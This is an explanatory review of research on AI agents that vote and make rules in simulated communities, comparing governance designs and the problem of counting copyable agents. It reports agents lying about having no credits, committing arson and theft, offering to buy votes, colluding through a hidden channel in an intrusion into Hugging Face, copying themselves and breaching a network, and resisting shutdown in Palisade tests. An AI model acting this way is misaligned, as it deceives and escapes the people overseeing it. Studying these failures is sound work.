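Across all three conditions, the agents made 2,171 proposals. Nearly half set catch limits, and 35% of those passed. Laws that would immediately remove a named agent made up 17% of proposals, and 1.6% of those laws passed.

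Rehm tried three changes under fatal scarcity. When one agent could enact laws alone, six of 40 runs succeeded. When the agents reasoned at length before they proposed and voted, 11 runs succeeded, all by removing members. When the community started with a treasury of 100 units, 11 runs also succeeded, and in ten of those all five agents survived. The treasury was large enough for every group, since a shortfall of seven units a round comes to at most 84 over the whole game if the lake stays full. But the agents still had to pass a law to distribute it, and all 11 successes came from three of the eight models.

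### Who goes, and when

Some laws remove an agent only if a future crisis occurs. The ballot's list of effects covers only immediate changes, so it omits these removals. Such laws passed more often in the live runs, so Rehm edited one from the logs into several versions and put them to a vote in 2,382 separate ballots. The version that removed a named agent at once passed 8% of the time, while the version that deferred the removal passed 55% of the time.

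Two-thirds of the voters who saw the usual summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in their written reasons, so they hadn't simply missed it. When Rehm showed voters the full program instead, support fell for both versions, but the gap remained, with 4% for immediate removal and 35% for deferred removal. Timing also mattered more than whether the ballot named the agent. In a follow-up, an immediate removal that the ballot described only as "1 agent" passed 15% of the time, still far below the deferred version.

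Agents were 11 percentage points less willing to remove themselves than a peer when the ballot named who would be removed, but the difference vanished when the removal was deferred and unnamed. Rehm concludes that how a choice is presented to agents affects their votes more than their ethical beliefs do. There is a less troubling explanation for the effect of deferral, which is that a removal that takes place only in a crisis may never happen, so a careful voter could reasonably prefer it. The result also fits Buchanan and Tullock's idea that people agree on general rules more easily when they don't know whom the rules will hurt.

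Another test provides stronger evidence because only a note beside the law changed. Under fatal scarcity, 34% of agents accepted their own removal when there was no note. A note about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to act in their own interest cut it to 2.5%. Across all conditions, support for removing a peer fell by 28 points when voters were told that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning, but by only 10 points when they were told that the peer would die.

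If the operator of the parts marketplace gave agents votes but wrote the ballots itself, it could therefore keep much of the real authority over the result. How much is uncertain, because the evidence comes from one fishery and five agents that ran on the same model in each game. The frequency of exile proposals may also partly reflect the available options, since Rehm's software let laws change six things, two of which were whether an agent was in the game and how many agents could be in it.

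### Five towns

Emergence World gives agents a wider range of things to do and more time to do them. Emergence AI built the simulation, and its staff ran and reported the study, so the evaluation isn't independent. Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. They lose energy constantly and die if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which they can earn by pitching their achievements to the other agents, who vote on the awards.

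An agent at the town hall can propose a new rule, a new article for the town's constitution, a sanction or the removal of another agent. Proposals pass with 70% approval. A separate AI system, the Town Hall Administrator, checks them for clarity and duplication and carries out the ones that pass. Every town starts with the same constitution and the same bans on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

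Akkil and colleagues ran five towns for up to 15 days. Four towns each ran on a single model, a different one in each, and the fifth combined all four models. They say they ran each set-up "several times" with broadly consistent outcomes, but they don't give the number and they report one representative run per town, so the table describes five runs.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Violence, theft and arson, as a share of actions | Voting | New constitutional articles | Confirmed deceptions |
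|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | Few proposals, high approval | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | No votes | 0 | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | Most votes of any town, roughly 55% in favour | 15 | 12 |

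Whether a town's agents followed the rules did not predict whether they survived. All ten agents survived in both the Claude and Gemini towns, although the Gemini agents committed violence, theft and arson throughout. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules and never voted, and all of them died. All the Grok agents died within four days.

The 98% approval rate in the Claude town falls in what Akkil and colleagues call the "rubber-stamp" band, which covers any rate above 85%. The agents had instructions to weigh each proposal critically and not to vote for everything. Each proposal received fewer than six votes on average, all from copies of one model, which probably shared many leanings. The approval rate is therefore weak evidence of the proposals' quality.

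The amount of law-making is also hard to interpret, because getting a proposal accepted was one way for agents in every town to replenish a need called "influence". The Claude agents may have added 32 articles, on subjects such as a tax on inaction and standards for testable claims, partly because the simulation rewarded them for it. Akkil and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents obeyed the articles they passed.

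The Claude town had no violence, theft or arson but more confirmed deception than any other. In 18 cases an agent told others it had no credits left, often adding that it was about to shut down, when the ledger showed it still had some. This count excludes 11 deceptive messages in experiments the agents had declared. Since the starting rules banned deception, the town was less law-abiding than its record on crime suggests.

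Agents in the Grok town made about 25 open offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades across all five towns. One was a vote for a vote, and in the other the recipient publicly rejected the payment and returned it.

### The mixed town

The mixed town comes closest to an ecosystem where different owners bring different agents. Its agents cast the most votes and agreed the least. About 55% of votes overall were in favour, so many proposals would have had difficulty reaching 70%. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 recorded acts of violence, theft or arson. A third Gemini agent committed three, so an observer couldn't have identified the main offenders by model alone.

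Huxiu reports that the other residents eventually proposed expelling Flora and Mira, and that the motion passed four to one, with Mira voting for it. Huxiu's count of the town's crimes doesn't match the figure from Akkil and colleagues, so its account should be treated with some caution. If the account is right, the expulsion contrasts with the fishery, where agents almost never expelled anyone. However, Flora and Mira had a long record of arson, while the agents facing exile in the fishery had usually done nothing wrong and only needed food.

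Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed none in their own town and 0.04% in the mixed town (three violations in 8,168 actions). The direction of these changes is plausible, but Grok played all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed town, so the difference might come from the roles. The Grok town also collapsed within days. Akkil and colleagues call their observations illustrations, not causal claims.

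### What the agents recognise, and what the prompts supply

Language models are trained on text about shared fisheries, prisoner's dilemmas and model societies. A model that recognises the experiment may reproduce the published result. The researchers may also have written the result into the instructions. The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers for these and other flaws, and only 14 met all six of its standards.

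The auditors showed the simulations' instructions to six recent models, which identified the purpose of the study in 65.2% of cases. The rate was 50.8% in a pilot review of 39 papers with older models, so better models may make this problem worse. The same six models judged that 50.6% of the instructions steered agents too strongly towards a result. This second figure is less reliable because the strictest model objected to 72% of the instructions and the most lenient to 27%, and the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers on a small sample.

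The auditors also reran five experiments with the flaws removed. One had found that agents in a group come to believe fake news, but the researchers had instructed the agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. Another had found that agents sort their friendships into the balanced patterns that a well-known theory predicts. The proportion of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% when the agents had to work out from conversation who was friends with whom. One result that held up was that agents form networks in which a few members have very many friends.

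The two kinds of simulation in which agents made binding rules seem to have different weaknesses. Among studies of public goods and shared resources, the type the fishery belongs to, only 10.5% hid their purpose from more than half of the models. Among studies of open-ended agent societies, 87.5% did, but only 37.5% avoided excessive steering. Both groups are small, with 28 and ten studies, and the audit covers papers up to May 2026, so it does not include Rehm's.

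Emergence World's instructions steered the agents a good deal. They told the "conflict mediator" to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist to take what it could. They also told every agent that punching or intimidating others would restore its influence, while warning that violence was a crime. So some of the disorder in the towns is unsurprising. The instructions can't explain the differences between the single-model towns, because all the agents received the same ones, but different instructions might change the ranking.

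The audit concerns claims about human society, and claims about agents should be held to a somewhat different standard. Lee and colleagues argue that agent societies are worth studying in their own right, not merely as models of human ones. If real buying agents would also recognise a shared-resource problem, then recognising it in a test is part of the behaviour under study. But agents might act differently when they can tell that nothing real is at stake. Recognising the problem also doesn't guarantee that they will reach the textbook solution. Nearly half of the groups without laws in Rehm's fishery failed even though there was enough fish for everyone.

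Researchers disagree about how much to trust such simulations in general. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, think that simulated human subjects could become useful if the field solves five problems that they consider tractable. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, warn that small choices about memory or interaction can grow into large differences between outcomes, so they want researchers to claim no more than their checks support. By that standard, Rehm's finding that wording sways votes on exile is fairly well supported, because it rests on thousands of ballots in which the rest of the decision stayed the same. The contrast between the five towns is poorly supported, because only one run is reported for each town.

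### Communities that include people

No human took part in these communities, and none of the agents acted for a human principal, so an agent that lost its place in the fishery lost only a game. If agents in the parts marketplace voted to exclude the foundry's agent, the foundry would lose sales and might sue, leave or send a different agent. Firms with no other supplier might overrule their own agents. The simulations don't include these reactions, so they can't show whether agents' rules would survive them.

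The simulations also can't show whether people would accept or obey rules that agents had written. The nearest case with real residents is the Californian village whose agents drafted a "living constitution", but there is no sign that anybody had to follow it. In the simulations, researchers held the constitutional rights throughout. They fixed the voting thresholds, decided what a law could change and wrote the constitution the towns started with.

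Involving people would also change the speed of law-making. The Claude town voted on 58 proposals in 15 days. If each had also needed the consent of ten firms, the firms' managers would have had to read almost four proposals a day, slow the agents down, or approve rules they hadn't read.

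## How could powers be divided so that neither side rules alone?

Managers could keep agents from ruling alone without reading every proposal. They could share a council with agents, or let agents write the everyday rules while people judge disputes and control the constitution. Researchers have published several such designs, but nearly all have not been built. We can work out what each design allows either side to do, but not yet how people and agents would behave under it.

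### Three humans and four agents

Suppose the parts marketplace lets a council of three humans and four agents set spending limits. Each member has one vote, and any four votes pass or repeal a rule. The four agents therefore win whenever they vote together, which they may well do if they run on the same model. They could raise the limit from $5,000 to $20,000 even if all three humans voted against it, and the humans would then need an agent's vote to lower it again.

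The operator adds a condition that at least two humans must agree, so the agents can't pass a rule alone. But a repeal has to meet the same conditions, and the three humans have only three votes, so they can't repeal a rule alone. Suppose two humans and two agents vote for the $20,000 limit, and within a month buying agents waste $60,000 on discs of the wrong size. If all three humans then want the old limit back but the four agents refuse, the $20,000 limit stays.

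A reserved power, which one group can use without the ordinary vote, removes this deadlock. For example, if any two humans have the power to suspend rules, they can suspend the $20,000 limit the same afternoon.

The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, gives a rough idea of what this costs the agents. Imagine the seven members joining the "yes" side one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one member's arrival turns a losing side into a winning one. A member's index is the share of orders in which that member is decisive. With any four votes enough, all seven members are equal, so the agents together hold 4/7 of the power. Once two humans must agree, an agent is decisive only if it joins fourth and at least two humans have joined before it. The agents' combined share is then

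$$\frac{12}{35}\times\frac{3}{4}+\frac{1}{35}\times 1=\frac{2}{7}.$$

The first term covers orders that begin with two humans and one agent, followed by another agent. The second covers orders that begin with all three humans, so the next member must be an agent. The same method gives a higher figure when the four agents always act together.

| Decision | Agents' share if they decide separately | Agents' share if they vote as one |
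|---|---|---|
| Pass or repeal a rule with any four votes | 57% | 100% |
| Pass or repeal a rule with four votes, including two humans | 29% | 50% |
| Suspend a rule with any two humans | 0% | 0% |

The power to suspend takes away the agents' ability to keep a rule in force on their own. Four agents could previously protect a rule against all three humans, but now a rule lasts only as long as two humans tolerate it. The agents' share in making rules doesn't shrink, because a rule that two humans oppose couldn't pass anyway.

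How much the agents lose also depends on what applies during a suspension. If the old $5,000 limit comes back into force, the humans can choose between two limits that the marketplace once adopted, but they can't invent a third. If nothing replaces the suspended rule, two humans could suspend the $5,000 limit and leave buyers with no limit, which amounts to making a new rule without an agent's vote. The constitution therefore has to specify what replaces a suspended rule. It might also exempt certain rules from suspension, such as a right for agents to state their case before the council votes. If suspensions lapsed after 30 days unless the council confirmed them, the agents would get back some protection, but they could also restore the deadlock by waiting for a suspension to lapse.

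### What each safeguard invites

The council has used a veto and a reserved power so far. It could also entrench some rules, or give them expiry dates.

| Safeguard | Example in the council | Failure it prevents | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Two humans, or all four agents, can block a change | One side imposes a rule that the other can't accept | Deadlock, and members who demand favours for their consent |
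| Entrenchment | Changing who sits on the council takes six votes of seven | A passing majority makes itself permanent | The council can't correct a mistake in its own design |
| Expiry date | A rule lapses after a year unless the council renews it | A bad rule survives because nobody can gather the votes to repeal it | A useful protection lapses through neglect or refusal |
| Reserved power | Two humans can suspend a rule | Harm continues while the council is deadlocked | An emergency power becomes the usual way to govern |

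A veto favours whoever is content with the current rule. A human who likes the $5,000 limit loses nothing by blocking every alternative, and an agent whose vote is needed for a majority could hold out for a larger computing budget. Buchanan and Tullock expected this kind of bargaining to make decisions take much more time and effort as the required vote approaches unanimity. A human veto also offers no protection if the humans never use it.

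Under the entrenched rule, a change to the seats needs votes from at least two humans and three agents, so neither group can enlarge itself alone. But if four agent seats later proved too many, three of the four agents would have to vote for a reduction, and agents in Rehm's fishery seldom passed a law that took away an agent's place.

Expiry dates suit permissions better than restrictions, because those who want to keep a rule must find the votes to renew it. If the $20,000 limit lapses after a year and the $5,000 limit then returns, two humans can end the experiment by declining to renew it. But if the $5,000 limit also expires, with no fallback, the four agents can get unlimited spending by refusing to renew it.

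A reserved power can also control an agent's access without changing the rules. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, describes the boundary between human and agent economies as a set of gates, including payment systems, legal standing, computing power and the labour market. People can open or close each gate separately, or make access depend on verified properties of the agent. The operator could cut one reckless buyer off from payments and leave the $20,000 limit in force for the other nine, which would intrude on the council much less than suspending its rule. Donnat warns against setting each gate without considering the others, because access to payments is riskier for an agent that can also earn money and buy computing power.

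In Donnat's account, an agent that can widen its own permissions has taken over some of its principal's power to set boundaries. On this view, humans should be slowest to give up control over those boundaries, even if they let agents vote on what happens within them.

### Agents legislate, software executes, humans judge

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives each branch of government to a different party, whereas a council shares one power among its members. Agents write the rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge what happens. This division is meant to address what the paper calls the "Logic Monopoly", in which agents from many owners together plan, perform and evaluate their work, and no human can see the whole.

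The agents' laws are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically and anyone can read. Ruan and Zhang arrange them in three tiers. Foundational contracts contain the system's purpose and hard limits, procedural contracts govern how the branches work, and operational contracts cover particular tasks, with their budgets, deadlines and quality standards. Humans write the top two tiers, and agents can't alter either. In Ostrom's terms, the agents hold collective-choice rights but no constitutional ones.

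A daily spending limit could belong to the operational tier, as a budget, or to a higher one, as a hard limit on agents. If the marketplace treated it as operational, a change would go through six stages:

1. An agent proposes a new limit. It needs five sponsors, which here means half of the ten trading agents.
2. A system-run "clerk" agent publishes evidence on past performance. The trading agents take a straw poll and then debate for up to three rounds, in random speaking order.
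3. The agents vote. At least 60% must take part, and each ranks all the options.
4. Software checks the winning option against the foundational contract. If humans have capped all limits at $10,000, for example, a limit of $12,000 fails here.
5. Another clerk agent enters the approved figure in a standard template.
6. Software compares the finished contract with the approved proposal and rejects it if any figure differs.

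The ranking in the third stage can change the result. Suppose four of ten agents prefer $20,000, then $12,000, then $5,000. Three prefer $12,000, then $5,000, then $20,000, and the other three prefer $5,000, then $12,000, then $20,000. If only first choices counted, $20,000 would lead with four votes. AgentCity uses Copeland's method, which compares the options in pairs. $12,000 beats $20,000 by six votes to four and $5,000 by seven to three, so it wins even though only three agents rank it first.

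Ruan and Zhang acknowledge a theorem that every such voting rule is open to strategic voting, unless it lets one voter dictate the result. They add software that looks for agents with suspiciously similar rankings and delays proposals that depend on their votes. Similar rankings might equally come from agents sharing a model, so the software could delay an honest majority.

In the human branch, every agent has a responsible human on record as its owner, and any agent or tool it creates inherits that owner. If an agent breaks a rule, its owner loses part of a deposit. An Override Panel with a quorum of at least five people can freeze operations, order sanctions and amend the constitution. People with links to a participating agent may not judge, and taking a panel member's deposit requires a two-thirds majority.

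Despite the three labels, this separation is incomplete. The panel that judges disputes can also rewrite the constitution, and the agents have no part in that decision. Ruan and Zhang write that the human branch can't initiate legislation, but the panel has little need to when it can lower the foundational cap to $5,000. Humans therefore rule alone at the constitutional level, though neither side does in everyday matters.

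The clerk agents are another weakness. They can't vote or trade, but they choose the evidence, run the debate and prepare the final text. Ruan and Zhang assume the clerks are trustworthy and leave corrupt ones to future work. That is a large assumption, given that a note beside a law moved support by tens of percentage points in Rehm's ballots.

The deposits would also have to be very large. At the prototype's settings, they deter an owner only if cheating would earn less than about ten cents, though Ruan and Zhang say these figures only illustrate the mechanism. For a high-risk job worth $100,000, their middle estimate of the deposit needed is about $376,000. They propose that small owners pool their deposits, which would make them easier to afford, but the other members would share the loss if one misbehaved.

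### What AgentCity has tested

Very little of this has been tried. Ruan and Zhang report that pilots with five agents and mock contracts showed the planned experiment was feasible. The full experiment, still in progress when they wrote, is designed to put 200 agents through 200 rounds under four forms of governance, with ten repetitions of each. Ruan and Zhang therefore acknowledge that their claims about the design aligning agents with society at large are hypotheses.

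Even complete results wouldn't show whether a real panel of human judges would act quickly or consistently, because a program with fixed decision rules plays the judges in the experiment. The results also wouldn't settle whether agents comply better with rules they made themselves. Ruan and Zhang plan to measure this by comparing rules in enforceable contracts with norms in the agents' instructions, but agents would probably comply more with the contracts because software enforces them, whoever wrote them.

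*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, applies the same three branches inside each job, so that no single agent plans, carries out and judges its own work. Under its design, an independent check must come before any irreversible action, and doubtful cases go to a "Judicial DAO". If the marketplace adopted this, a contract would fix the new $20,000 limit before the buying agent started work, and a separate verifier would compare a $15,000 order with that limit before the order could go ahead.

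This design would make agents "legally identifiable business entities", which fits awkwardly with AgentCity's rule that a human answers for every agent. If the foundry's agent were a separate business, it would need assets to pay for a bad batch of discs, or the foundry would still have to pay. The paper's main demonstration is a written walkthrough of how the design would handle an international financial settlement. Ruan concedes that more theory is needed to explain when participants would accept such a body's decisions as legitimate. Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and token the design would use, so an independent trial would be especially valuable.

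### Two tiers of rules, and something to check them

AgentCity bars agents from its upper tiers. Ghoroghi's agenda for buildings also has an entrenched upper tier, but it doesn't specify who takes part in amending that tier, so agents could be included.

The main design question is which rules belong in each tier. Ghoroghi starts from the fact that owners, tenants and operators often can't agree even on how likely different futures are, such as energy prices over the next 25 years. Rules that will need revision should go in a tier that is easy to change, and rules that have to survive disagreement about the future should go in one that is hard to change. A spending limit in dollars belongs in the easy-to-change tier because a rise in the price of brake discs makes it obsolete, while a ban on selling brakes without a safety certificate belongs in the hard-to-change tier.

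In the marketplace, seven of the ten firms could therefore raise the limit to $20,000, but dropping the certificate requirement would take nine firms and the operator. A verifier independent of the trading agents would check each order against both rules. The day after a vote to raise the limit, it would allow an order for $15,000 of certified discs but block an order for uncertified ones, however many agents supported it.

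In a building, the verifier is a digital twin, a computer model that sensors keep up to date. It checks the agents' collective decisions before they reach the equipment. If the agents agree to turn off the heating in an occupied flat, and the model predicts that the flat will become dangerously cold, the command doesn't execute. Ghoroghi contrasts this with a fine, which works only on an agent that values what the institution can take away.

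Simple interlocks can also block commands, but Ghoroghi's verifier must state how uncertain it is, give reasons, and allow for appeal and remedy. These duties matter because the verifier can be wrong. Its sensors drift, and its model of the building may contain mistakes. The agenda leaves two questions for future research: who audits the verifier, and what happens after it wrongly blocks a command.

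The method would be weaker in a marketplace, because payment software can check only a certificate, which someone may have forged, whereas a temperature sensor measures the flat directly. Whoever maintains the verifier also gains authority over both tiers of rules, because the way the software applies them can weaken rules in either tier equally easily.

### Sixteen functions, most of them missing

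These designs focus on making, applying and judging rules. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that any lasting society must also secure resources, hold its members together and preserve its values. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) uses his theory as a checklist for agents on the open internet, dividing society into four parts with four functions each.

| Part of society | Its four functions | Its role when the spending limit changes |
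|---|---|---|
| Economic (securing resources) | Investment, production, enterprise, economic commitments | Agents place larger orders, and firms put up larger deposits |
| Political (pursuing common goals) | Administration and resources, executive implementation, legislation and parties, authority and legitimation | The firms vote on the limit, and the operator enters it |
| Community (holding members together) | Allocation and interests, citizenship and enforcement, judging and interpretation, basic norms | An auditor watches for breaches, and an arbitrator rules on split orders |
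| Fiduciary (preserving values) | Education and culture, kinship and socialisation, moral community, ultimate values | Newcomers learn the rule, and the firms ask whether it serves the market's purpose |

In Ruan's scheme, values should constrain community norms, norms should constrain politics, and politics should constrain the economy. Ruan compares this to a thermostat, which controls a furnace that has far more energy. In an agent society, human commitments would provide the thermostat's setting. The scheme is less clear about who should perform the other functions. A reader could use it to notice that a marketplace has no court, but not to decide whether humans or agents should sit on one.

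Ruan applied the checklist to the ecosystem around OpenClaw, which includes a public registry of skills and Moltbook, a social network for agents. Ruan divided each function into four sub-functions, which gave 64 yes-or-no questions. Based on public documents, at most 19% of the sub-functions (about 12) were in place, although other scoring methods gave 17% to 30%. The ecosystem had technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and the political and fiduciary parts had the fewest sub-functions in place.

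Ruan also found no coordination between the 16 functions, and none of the 12 expected pathways between the four parts was operating. These pathways should carry money, power, influence and commitments to shared values from one part to another. In the marketplace, a pathway would be missing if the auditor found split orders every week but had no way to report the problem to the firms that set the limit.

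However, the lack of an institution doesn't prove that one is needed. Ten firms can trade brake discs without a moral community of agents, and the low score partly reflects how much Parsons thought a society required. Ruan accepts that the scheme is a specification, not a prediction of what agents will do. Deceptive agents would treat its institutions as obstacles to get around.

### More machinery, or more people?

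The remedies so far mostly add more software, such as clerk agents, verifiers and automatic checks. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, think this is part of the problem. They regard algorithms as institutions because algorithms influence who gets what and set the terms on which people interact. AI agents are unusual because they are both institutions and participants. The marketplace's auditing agent, for instance, works under the spending rule and also determines how strictly the rule applies. Adding another agent to watch the auditor creates the same problem one level up, and each added layer leaves less for people to decide.

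Almeida and colleagues want humans to lead audits and to define and record agents' goals, so that responsibility can be traced to a person. They also want authority to be polycentric, meaning that several centres hold it independently, with room for supervised local experiments. They point to GovAI, a platform where Australian public servants can try AI tools in controlled conditions.

A higher spending limit would then begin as a local trial. Three firms might adopt a $20,000 limit for a month, after writing down what they wanted their agents to achieve with it. Human auditors would examine the purchases, and people affected by them, such as the bus company's mechanics, would have a say in whether to continue the trial. Other firms could try $12,000 or keep the old limit.

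This gives people more to do than AgentCity does, and it limits the damage from a bad rule to three firms. But Almeida and colleagues observe that machines decide faster than humans can oversee them, a problem their proposals don't solve. Auditors who inspect a month of purchases may learn a lot about the limit but be weeks too late to stop a wrong order.

### Rules for members who can be replaced

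Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, draws on some of the same social science but asks which parts of it will work for agents. The article proposes seven principles and applies them to scientific publishing. They would affect a change to the spending limit as follows:

1. *Reciprocal contributions.* A firm that wants the others to consider its proposal must also help to evaluate theirs.
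2. *Accountable authority.* The operator gives reasons for its decisions, and firms can appeal to someone independent.
3. *Separate functions.* One group checks whether the evidence on missed discounts is sound, and another decides how much risk is worth taking.
4. *Independent judgement.* Advising agents run on different models and record their views before they see each other's.
5. *Criticism and correction.* Anyone with new evidence can reopen the decision.
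6. *Human direction.* People decide how large a loss is acceptable, and agents look for the limit that fits.
7. *Learning.* The marketplace compares results under different rules and revises them under human oversight.

Törnberg expects these to conflict at times. Required evaluations may be careless, and a public record that helps auditors may also help agents coordinate. The article opens with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from each other, found a channel, divided up tasks, and in about 700 cases took part in an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Separating agents into formal branches gives little protection if those that propose rules can privately message those that check them.

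These principles are hypotheses too. Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that implements five of the principles, but the article reports no results from it. The article proposes giving matched populations of agents different institutions and comparing what they achieve and whether they stay within human constraints.

Several of the principles come from Elinor Ostrom's work on fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had long governed. She found that the successful ones tended to share eight features, which Garrido-Merchán restates for AI. Unlike the people she studied, agents can copy themselves, lose their memory overnight or change identity. These differences would weaken some of the principles more than others.

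| Ostrom's principle | What it requires | Effect of copying, resetting or replacing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the shared resource is and who may use it | Severe: one member can become a hundred |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits suit the place, and benefits match contributions | Moderate: an agent can take its share and return under a new identity that owes nothing |
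| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Severe if agents hold their own votes, slight if firms hold them |
| Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to them | Moderate: monitors can see a breach but may not connect it with earlier ones |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties grow with the seriousness and context of the offence | Severe: a fresh copy has no record and may have nothing to lose |
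| Conflict resolution | Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Slight if good records exist and someone can pay |
| Right to organise | Governments don't challenge the group's right to make its rules | None directly |
| Nested layers | Larger systems build on smaller self-governing groups | Indirect: each layer inherits errors about who belongs to the one beneath |

The principles that depend most on the same participants staying over time are clear boundaries, graduated sanctions and, once agents vote for themselves, collective choice. The right to organise depends instead on governments. Ruan and Zhang count this principle as met because outsiders can't override the agents' contracts on the blockchain, but this claims more than their technology can deliver, since a court could still order the bus company to stop using them.

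Törnberg would attach accountability to lasting human or organisational operators and keep records of which model did what. AgentCity's ownership chain follows the same idea. Suppose the marketplace warns the bus company's agent for splitting orders, and the company replaces the agent the next day. If the warning is recorded against the company instead of the agent, the replacement does not start with a clean record, and the next offence brings a fine.

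This fix works better for sanctions than for the council of seven. An agent on the council has its own vote, and the company that runs it could replace it the night before a decision. The three humans would have no way of knowing whether the agent voting was the one they had argued with.

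## How can agents be counted and held to account when they can be copied?

A company that can replace its agent overnight can also copy it. If the parts marketplace gave every agent a vote, the bus company could start 99 copies of its buying agent before the next decision and outvote the other nine firms' agents by 100 to nine. This is a Sybil attack, which means gaining influence by posing as many participants. The bus company's 100 agents are all real, unlike the fake accounts that have long troubled online communities, so the company breaks no rule until the marketplace defines what counts as one agent.

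### What counts as one agent?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who asks a Claude agent to speed up their home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, which work with models from several other companies, and one of the agents accesses a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI calls, some of the agents no longer exist. It is unclear whether the story involves 18 Claude agents or one agent running in 18 places.

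The marketplace could count models, running instances, accounts or owners.

| Unit | If an owner copies an agent | If two agents merge | If the agent's model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The count stays the same, but firms that use the same model share one vote | Nothing changes if they ran on the same model | The old voter disappears and a new one replaces it |
| Running instance | Every copy adds a vote | One vote disappears | The new instance is a new voter with no record |
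| Account | Copies can share an account, but the owner can open more | One agent may now control two votes | Nothing changes, even if the agent now behaves differently |
| Owner | Nothing changes | Nothing changes unless the owners merge too | Nothing changes |

A blockchain account is less reliable than it looks, because whoever holds its private key controls it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls this kind of authority a transferable "bearer asset". An owner could sell an account along with its vote and its good record. The technical standards are also young. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents had become final.

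Counting owners passes the tests best. A firm can still get extra votes by setting up subsidiaries, although that is slower and more expensive than copying software. But counting owners gives the vote to the bus company rather than to its agents, so if agents are to have votes of their own, the marketplace needs a way to tell one agent from another.

For that purpose, Arbel and colleagues would look for a coherent set of goals. By that test, 100 copies that pursue the same result, regardless of which one achieves it, are in effect one agent, while 100 copies that each pursue their own success are rivals. Tests by Palisade Research offer some evidence that models can respond to this difference. Several models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that no other copy existed. However, that instruction also said the model would never run again, so the models may have been reacting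 to the shutdown being permanent. The marketplace also can't read an agent's goals from its software, and two copies that behave alike today may have different goals.

### Separate owners, similar votes

Suppose the marketplace grows to 100 firms and allows one agent vote per firm. A firm can no longer gain votes by copying its agent, but the 100 votes may still reflect far fewer than 100 independent opinions, because many of the agents run on the same model or on models with similar training.

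The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Let each agent have a probability p of choosing the better option, and score a vote as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A single vote then has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two votes, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always match. The derivation in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds the n variances to the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p), and divides by n². The average of the votes therefore has variance

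$$p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

With m independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent voices:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For 100 agents with ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding 900 more agents barely changes it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

The formula describes how much the average vote fluctuates, which doesn't fully determine how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) explains why with a mixture of copied and independent votes. Suppose 99 agents are each right 60% of the time. If they form three independent blocs of 33, and each bloc votes as one, the average correlation is 0.33 and the majority is right 65% of the time. If instead all 99 copy a single vote 33% of the time and vote independently otherwise, the correlation is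 the same but the majority is right about 85% of the time. A marketplace therefore needs to know which agents vote together as well as the average correlation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. In a second dataset of 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so firms could make their agents' votes less independent by upgrading to more accurate models.

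*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated ρ directly, which these percentages don't measure. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine had about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more similar models could not have raised that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Changing the prompts and the randomness of the answers made little difference. The comparable number of effective votes for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets, though this may favour them because the "right" answer was whatever most of the human annotators had chosen.

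When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluators.

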